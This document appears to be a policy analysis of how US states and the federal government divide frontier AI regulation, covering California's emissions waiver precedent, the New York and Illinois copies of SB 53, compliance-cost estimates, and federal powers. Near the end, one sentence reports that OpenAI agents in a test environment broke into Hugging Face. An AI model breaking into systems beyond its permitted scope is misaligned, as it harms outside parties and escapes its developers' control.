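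A large state has an advantage because a developer would lose more revenue by leaving it. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in the United States, spread evenly by population. Vermont accounts for about $1 million of that, so the developer would probably stop selling there if a Vermont rule cost $2 million a year to follow. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the population and account for about $100 million, which the developer could hardly give up. California also has power over the developers based there, wherever their customers are.

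Whether one standard costs a company less than two depends on the rule. A published safety plan spreads easily because, once a company has written one for California, writing a different one for Ohio would only add work. People in Ohio can read the California plan too, although Ohio can't fine the company for breaking California's law. The audit Illinois requires should also affect other states, since the auditor will examine procedures the company uses for all its frontier models. If the auditor finds that nobody is checking the test logs, the company has little reason to fix that only for Illinois.

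A state's ban on a product feature is much less likely to become national practice. Suppose a feature earns $50 million a year nationally, including about $1 million in Minnesota, and blocking it there costs $100,000. If Minnesota bans it, the company will block it there and keep selling it everywhere else, much as xAI changed Grok only in that state. But if compliance required a separately trained model, the company would drop the feature nationwide, because a second training run would cost far more than most single features earn.

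### The car-emissions precedent

California set vehicle emission standards before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles but let California ask for a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) explains that only California qualifies, because no other state had adopted such standards before 30 March 1966.

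California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant the waiver unless it finds one of three things:

1. California's determination is arbitrary;
2. the state doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions"; or
3. the standards are inconsistent with the part of the Clean Air Act that governs federal vehicle standards, which deals with matters such as feasibility and lead time.

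Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but they can't write a third standard of their own. Their text must be identical to California's, and they must give manufacturers two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the California standards. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new light-vehicle registrations. Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* (2026) says manufacturers can build "federal cars" or "California cars", but Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that many build every car to California's standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the industry adapted to two standards, but not to more.

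Congress also copied California directly. In 1988 the state began requiring new cars to have devices that monitor their emission controls. Two years later Congress required them nationwide, as Judge Beryl Howell recounts in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. A federal law like this applies the rule even to manufacturers that would rather build one car for California and another for the rest of the country.

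For decades the waivers were fairly safe. The EPA refused one in full only once, in 2008. It withdrew one in 2019, but a later administration restored it. In 2025 the Trump administration tried a faster method, in which the EPA reclassified three existing waivers as "rules", which Congress can repeal under the Congressional Review Act without a Senate filibuster. Congress repealed all three, and Trump signed the repeals in June. California and ten other states sued the same day, according to Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*.

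The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, one of them from 2009, and another two in July. On 2 September Howell blocked the reclassification of the four while California's lawsuit continues. The administration appealed, and on 4 November senior Senate Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California's agreement with truck makers has not kept its rules out of court either. In 2023 the truck makers promised to follow the state's standards whatever happened to the waivers, but in October 2026 the administration urged a judge to stop California from enforcing stricter rules on them (Chiem, 2026, *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*).

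### What carries over to AI

Like a car design, a frontier model costs a great deal to develop and much less to supply to one more customer, so developers have good reason to sell the same model everywhere.

No AI statute grants California a waiver like the one it has for cars. For now, this leaves states freer to regulate AI than cars. They need no federal permission, and New York can improve on California's law instead of copying it word for word. But the country could also end up with more than two standards, and if Congress limited how strict state AI laws could be, California would have no waiver to protect it.

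A waiver modelled on the Clean Air Act would also be hard to justify for catastrophic risk. California got its exception partly because its smog was unusually bad, whereas a pathogen designed with an AI model would threaten every state. California would have to justify a waiver by its experience as a regulator and the number of developers based there. Congress could still copy the Act's limit of two standards, one federal and one Californian, by letting other states adopt California's frontier rules but not write their own.

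States can also enforce their rules for cars easily, by refusing to register one that doesn't comply. The closest equivalent for AI is the ownership statement that New York and Illinois require. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires developers to renew the statement at least every two years, but it includes no information about how dangerous a model is.

### How New York and Illinois copied SB 53

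New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the New York bill would have barred developers from releasing models in the state if they posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents, a much stronger rule than any in SB 53. The governor then negotiated an amendment. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled largely on California's law. Copying California made the two laws more uniform but removed New York's limit on dangerous releases.

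Illinois borrowed from both states.

| | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Took over from SB 53 | Thresholds for computing power and revenue; definition of catastrophic risk; safety plan; risk summaries; 24-hour warning of imminent danger | The same, plus special whistleblower protection |
| Changed | 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days; higher fines for repeat violations | The same changes as New York |
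| Added | Ownership statement; a new office that can write rules, paid for by developers | Ownership statement, as in New York; yearly outside audit |
| Left out | Special whistleblower protection | New York's new office |

Some of the copying is very close. New York's law, for example, has a separate section for SB 53's rule that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

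Utah's proposal, HB 286, used the same $500 million revenue test and 15-day reporting deadline as California, but added child-protection plans for chatbots. If its sponsor, Fiefia, keeps that deadline when he reintroduces the bill, a developer that already reports to New York within 72 hours could send Utah the same report on the same day. The federal FRONTIER Act also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from California's SB 53.

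Lawyers disagree about what this copying has produced. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and nationwide. Skadden says Illinois is adding to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Both are partly right, because the frontier laws are converging but are a small part of state AI law, and rules on hiring tools, therapy chatbots and political advertising vary much more.

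The states' rules are converging in form, but their strictness is still changing. California's November report recommends a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. If the Legislature agrees, California, which started with the longest deadline of the three states, will have the shortest, and developers will again have to report faster.

### Two duties that fit and two that clash

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028, a large developer has good reason to believe that one of its models has caused an incident that all three states require it to report. New York and Illinois want the report by 9 a.m. on 4 March, and California wants it by 16 March. The company writes one report containing everything that any of the states requires and sends it on 3 March. By following the strictest law, it complies with all three. It must send four copies, because in Illinois both the emergency agency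 and the attorney general receive one (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

A company can't solve the problem by following the strictest law when two states' requirements conflict. Keith reports that Schruers described such a conflict between age checks and privacy rules. For example, State A might require a chatbot company to keep proof of each age check for two years, while State B requires it to delete identity documents within a day. The company can usually treat the two states' users differently, but a student who lives in State B and attends college in State A might come under both laws. The company couldn't both keep a copy of her passport to satisfy State A and delete it to satisfy State B. It could keep only a note that she is over 18, if State A accepted that as proof. Otherwise, it would have to turn her away.

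The three frontier laws contain no obvious contradiction like this, so their main extra burden is duplicated paperwork. A 2024 federal estimate gives a rough idea of how much. The Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, works this out as 333 hours per company. He also asked three AI chatbots for estimates, and the highest was 1,140 hours in the first year.

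If three states each required a separate 1,140 hours of work a year, all done by lawyers at $100.61 an hour (a wage from an official California study), the total cost would be about $344,000, or 0.07 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. This leaves out audits and safety testing, which could cost much more. Industry groups also told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Even ten times the cost would be less than 1 percent of that company's revenue.

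### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that Schruers heads, puts the cost of differing rules much higher. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

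The smaller part is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. CCIA expects the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Its own research found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. It assumes that preemption would increase AI use among contractors by 20 percent, raising productivity by 3 percent (a fifth of 15), and that contractors would pass on the savings.

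The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of the increase. But CCIA credits the entire 1.5 percent to preemption in its table, in effect assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy through 2035 if states could still regulate it. That is very hard to believe, since the workers in CCIA's own research became more productive in a country without preemption.

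The two parts also contradict each other, because the first assumes that preemption increases AI use by only 20 percent. If preemption also caused only a fifth of the growth, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. Even that total would depend on the 20 percent figure, which CCIA assumes without measuring.

Six months earlier, in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled mainly because he changed how he counted growth. The earlier estimate added a flat $120 billion to GDP every year, while in the later one the gain grows to $659 billion a year by 2035. Neither figure measures the effect of state laws. He counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, but a count of laws doesn't show how many conflict. His calculation also leaves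 out any harm that state laws prevent.

There seems to be no independent estimate of what preemption would save. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The nearest official figures are for California's proposed privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. According to Rinehart, the state's economists expected those two sets of rules to cost businesses about $1 billion in the first year and between $156 million and $312 million a year afterward. These figures measure the full cost of the rules, which preemption would save only if nothing replaced them. If Congress replaced them with identical federal rules, businesses in California would still pay most of that cost, and businesses in other states would start paying too.

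### Small firms

Small firms have a stronger case against differing state rules than frontier developers do. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state and start-ups can't. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, writes that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, but that figure doesn't measure what the laws have cost them. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites a European finding that compliance makes up 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The study covered a single set of rules, so it is weak evidence of what differing rules cost.

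The frontier laws mostly don't affect small firms, because their main duties apply only to large developers. Many laws on the use of AI have lower thresholds or none. An Illinois law on AI in hiring covers any employer with at least one employee, according to the Cicero Institute's *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It* (2026). Colorado's original AI Act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments, S&P Global reported. A ten-person company that hires in five states could therefore face several notice rules but no frontier rules. An override limited to frontier laws, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would give that company almost no relief.

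A revenue threshold can also discourage growth, since a company that crosses it takes on every duty at once. Given the paperwork costs estimated above, few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million. The incentive to stay small would be stronger if a state set the threshold at $5 million and required an expensive audit above it.

### Have companies left or changed their products?

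A few companies have withheld particular products from states with strict laws. After Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025, the therapy app Ash blocked users there. In 2018 Google did not offer Illinois and Texas users a feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings, apparently because of those states' biometric data laws. A company can switch off products like these in one state at little cost.

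Illinois's biometric privacy law led one company to change its business across the country. Civil-liberties groups sued Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, under the law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The restriction applied nationwide because Clearview agreed to it in the settlement, not because the Illinois law controlled sales in other states.

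The effect on frontier developers is harder to isolate. xAI published a safety framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, but it had published earlier versions that year. The European Union also requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, so its rules may have contributed to changes that people attribute to California.

A safety-plan law gives a developer little reason to move its headquarters. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its customers in New York. Moving would make more sense if California limited how developers use AI in their own research, because a company could do that research elsewhere and keep selling to Californians. California's SB 53 does not seem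 to have deterred investors either, judging by the venture capital that went to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the law's first year in force.

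## What a national government can do that a state cannot

California can influence what a company does in other states if the company is based in California or wants to keep its customers there. It has no such influence over a Chinese developer that wants American chips, or over foreign spies who want to steal an American model. Only the national government has the powers to deal with them.

| Power | What the federal government can do | Closest state substitute |
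|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Refuse licences to sell advanced chips abroad | Very little; a state could make its own data centres check who rents their chips |
| Classified threat information | Collect it and use it to judge which models are dangerous | Developers' reports, plus whatever federal officials choose to share |
| Weapons testing | Test models against secret knowledge of how weapons work | Private evaluators, for biological and cyber risks but not nuclear ones |
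| Defence and intelligence | Use AI in the armed forces and spy on foreign AI projects | None abroad; National Guard cyber units can help after an attack at home |
| Border and trade measures | Ban or tax foreign products | Refuse to buy them |
| Treaties | Agree binding limits with other countries | Informal cooperation |
| Nationwide orders | Stop a company from offering a model anywhere in the country | An order to a company based in the state |

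Chip controls come closest to determining who can build a frontier model, because training one takes thousands of advanced chips and American companies design most of the best ones. The Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers may get them. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. A state can't do any of this. The Constitution bars states from taxing exports without Congress's consent, and a state ban on chip sales to China would almost certainly fail for the same reason as Massachusetts's sanctions on Burma.

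The federal government doesn't always use this power well. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Some of the approved companies had ties to suppliers of China's military, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues cite.

The federal government also has better access to secret information. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The agencies use classified tests of cyberattack skills to decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Since 2010 the federal government has had a programme for sharing classified information with state officials, but it chooses who gets a security clearance and what they may see. California can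 learn from incident reports how a model behaved in a developer's laboratory, but not which foreign government is trying to steal it.

Secrecy also limits what a state can test. To check whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which is a federal secret. IFP expects federal testers to develop such tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Biological risks are easier for a state to test, because universities and private evaluators have many of the necessary experts.

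States have slightly more room to act in trade and diplomacy than the Constitution's text suggests. Several states banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, although residents could still download it themselves. A federal import ban would also have trouble stopping people from copying a file. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but California has linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's challenge to that agreement. California could probably agree to share testing methods with Britain's AI Security Institute, but it could not negotiate with China over a limit on AI training.

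The federal government has already taken an American frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and they went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. No state could have used export law this way, and California's proposed shutdown order would face a constitutional challenge over its effect on users outside the state. But the episode is weak evidence that the federal government has a working system for stopping dangerous models. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, in which government testers played only a minor part. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* links it to a dispute involving the Pentagon, so safety may not have been the main reason.

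### Staff, money and skill

Those testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for skills that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it also evaluates models from rival countries, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

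CAISI has a surprisingly small budget. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). A loan from another federal fund raised the total to about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $27 million and 34 more positions, as NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre $20 million a year, thinks it needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

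Hiring is another problem. The budget request offers an AI evaluation scientist about $144,000 to $169,000 a year. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies pay. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days in the job. His successor resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. All six of its teams were "not hiring at this time" when NIST updated *Careers at CAISSI* on 30 September.

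Transformer reports that many consider the American centre's staff among the strongest technical experts in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none from the American centre, though the centre may have reported findings that the companies did not publish.

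There seems to be no public count of the people in California's Office of Emergency Services who read frontier developers' reports, and New York's new office had not yet begun enforcing its law. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so by a rough calculation a state could hire 28 of them for $10 million a year. New York could raise that sum by charging ten large developers an average of $1 million each, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

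A state would have one advantage in recruiting, because many AI researchers are foreign. CAISI hires only American citizens, whereas the Supreme Court ruled in *Sugarman v. Dougall* (1973) that New York could not reserve its permanent civil service jobs for citizens.

A well-funded state office could match CAISSI at work that depends mainly on good staff, such as reading safety plans, investigating incidents and questioning a developer's engineers. It would be at a very large disadvantage in work that depends on secrets, because it would lack the national laboratories and intelligence agencies that CAISSI can consult.

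### Why a state may choose the wrong level of safety

Even a state with enough experts may have weak reasons to use them. Suppose a safety rule would cost the country an amount C each year and prevent expected harm worth H. The country gains if

H > C.

A state considers its own share of each. If it would suffer a share p of the harm and bears a share q of the cost, it gains only if

pH > qC, which is the same as H/C > q/p.

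California has about 11.5 percent of the US population, so its share p of a harm that falls evenly across the country is about 0.115. Its share q of the cost is harder to estimate. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies were in California, so 60 percent is a reasonable guess. The ratio q/p is then about 5.2, which means a rule has to prevent more than five times as much harm as it costs before California gains from it.

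If a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of expected harm, the country gains $200 million. California avoids $34.5 million of that harm but bears $60 million of the cost, so it loses $25.5 million and has a reason to reject the rule.

A state with few developers has the opposite problem. Ohio has about 3.5 percent of the country's population. If it bears 1 percent of a rule's cost, it gains whenever the rule prevents harm worth more than 29 percent of that cost. Ohio would favour a $100 million rule that prevents only $50 million of harm, even though the country as a whole would lose. In practice, Ohio has much less power to impose such a rule than California does.

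The figure of 5.2 probably overstates California's reluctance, because companies pass some costs on to customers and shareholders elsewhere. If half the cost spreads evenly across the country, California's share falls to about 36 percent and the ratio to 3.1. The ratio also matters less for a catastrophe, where H might be a hundred times C. But nobody knows H, and a legislature that doubts the danger can choose a low estimate.

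The national government has the same problem on a larger scale. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If a pathogen would harm every country in proportion to its population, and Americans would pay 80 percent of the cost of preventing it, they would gain only if the worldwide harm exceeded 20 times the total cost. This is an argument for a treaty, since most of the benefit of a national law would go to people who had not paid for it.

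Voters don't use this formula, though, and public opinion can push a state towards stricter rules. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 percent said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent said they were optimistic or excited. *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Sanders, 2026) cites a national poll in which 66 percent of registered voters were concerned about AI. A legislator seeking re-election may support a rule even if most of its benefits go to other states.

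Reputation can also give a state a reason to regulate. If California's politicians chose not to regulate a company and it caused a disaster, people would blame them. Sanders argues that AI won't succeed commercially unless the public trusts it. If that is right, a credible safety law could help companies in the state that passed it.

Tax revenue is a less certain counterweight. In the short run, it makes California reluctant to upset an industry that has helped balance its budget. But no state would lose more if a disaster led Congress to shut that industry down. A legislature that plans ten years ahead should therefore be willing to give up some revenue for safety, though legislators may not plan that far ahead.

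The record fits both the formula and the counterweights. California was the first state to have a law on frontier developers in force, which a simple reading of the formula would not predict. But that law, SB 53, places little burden on developers, and the governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047.

### What Washington had done by late 2026

The federal government had used little of its power over American developers by early December 2026. Its most prominent measure was the voluntary September accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and which provides for internal and external reviews, according to CBS News. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

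The Federal Trade Commission had also begun investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission can demand documents and sue, but an investigation doesn't create a safety rule for the industry, and a case could take years.

Federal model testing continued, but the public learned less from it. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June. However, NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope closer ties to the president will bring more money.

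None of this required much of developers. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals for building or releasing a model. No federal statute specific to frontier AI required a company to publish a safety plan, let the government test a model or report a loss of control. Bills to create such duties were still before Congress. California, though it has less power than the federal government, already required safety plans and some incident reports.

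A state law can reduce expected risk more than a stronger federal law if the federal law is unlikely to pass. Suppose a federal law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 40 percent but has only a 10 percent chance of passing within two years. Its expected reduction is 4 percent, so a state law that is certain to pass and cuts the risk by 6 percent would do more good. If the federal law's chance of passing rose to 25 percent, its expected reduction would be 10 percent, which is more than the state law's.

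These numbers are invented, and a country doesn't have to choose one law or the other. The important question is how a state law affects the chance of a federal one. It could raise that chance by giving Congress a working example, or lower it by making members feel that someone has already dealt with the problem. The argument for the weaker government applies only to work that both governments can do. California, for example, can't make up for a Commerce Department that licenses chip exports carelessly, however active the state is.

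### The governors' plan and the case for overlap

State governors have proposed how to divide this work. On 22 November 2026, the National Governors Association announced AI principles that it hopes will make state rules more consistent and guide the incoming Congress, according to its *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, led the effort with two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah.

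Under the governors' plan, the federal government would deal with national and international risks from developing AI, while states would govern how people and organisations use it in areas they already oversee. The governors ask the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). They also warn that they will judge any attempt to override state law by their association's existing principles of federalism.

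Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that the plan calls for independent safety reviews of frontier models and for reports of serious security breaches and safety incidents. Safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, or favour large companies over small ones.

This split fits the strengths of each level of government fairly well. The national government would handle chips, espionage and treaties, which states cannot, and states would keep regulating hospitals, schools and employers. The split would also spare a developer from answering to several regulators about the same training run.

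But development and use overlap. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment, so the failure occurred during development, but the victim was an outside company that had not bought or used the model. Under a strict split between the two, the state where such a victim does business might have to wait for the federal government to act. The split would also give the federal government authority over most of what SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it cover, before any federal law had replaced them.

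Overlapping authority gives the public a second chance if one regulator fails. Suppose a federal office misses 40 percent of serious warnings and a state office misses 50 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 20 percent of serious warnings would be missed by both. The real figure would be higher, because the two offices would often rely on the same report from the same company. But they would have different staff and political leaders. A president who wanted to protect a company could tell federal officials to ignore a warning, but could not give that order to an elected state attorney general.

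Sanders points out that federal and state governments already share authority over workplace safety, the environment, financial services, consumer protection and food. For frontier AI, the extra cost of shared authority may be modest because existing rules have similar requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and international frameworks converge on disclosing safety plans, assessing dangerous capabilities and reducing risk, though they differ more in what they cover.

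Overlapping state and federal authority also creates risks. Each office may assume that the other is investigating, and every extra office that holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. In an emergency, one government might order a model shut down while the other orders the company to keep it running for the armed forces. Congress could reduce these problems by making federal emergency orders prevail, requiring the two levels of government to share incident reports, and setting security standards for any office that receives the reports.

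Shared authority is therefore most useful for incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection, where a second regulator can catch what the first missed. It would be much less useful for chip exports or nuclear weapons tests, because a state has neither the legal power nor the classified information to correct a federal mistake.
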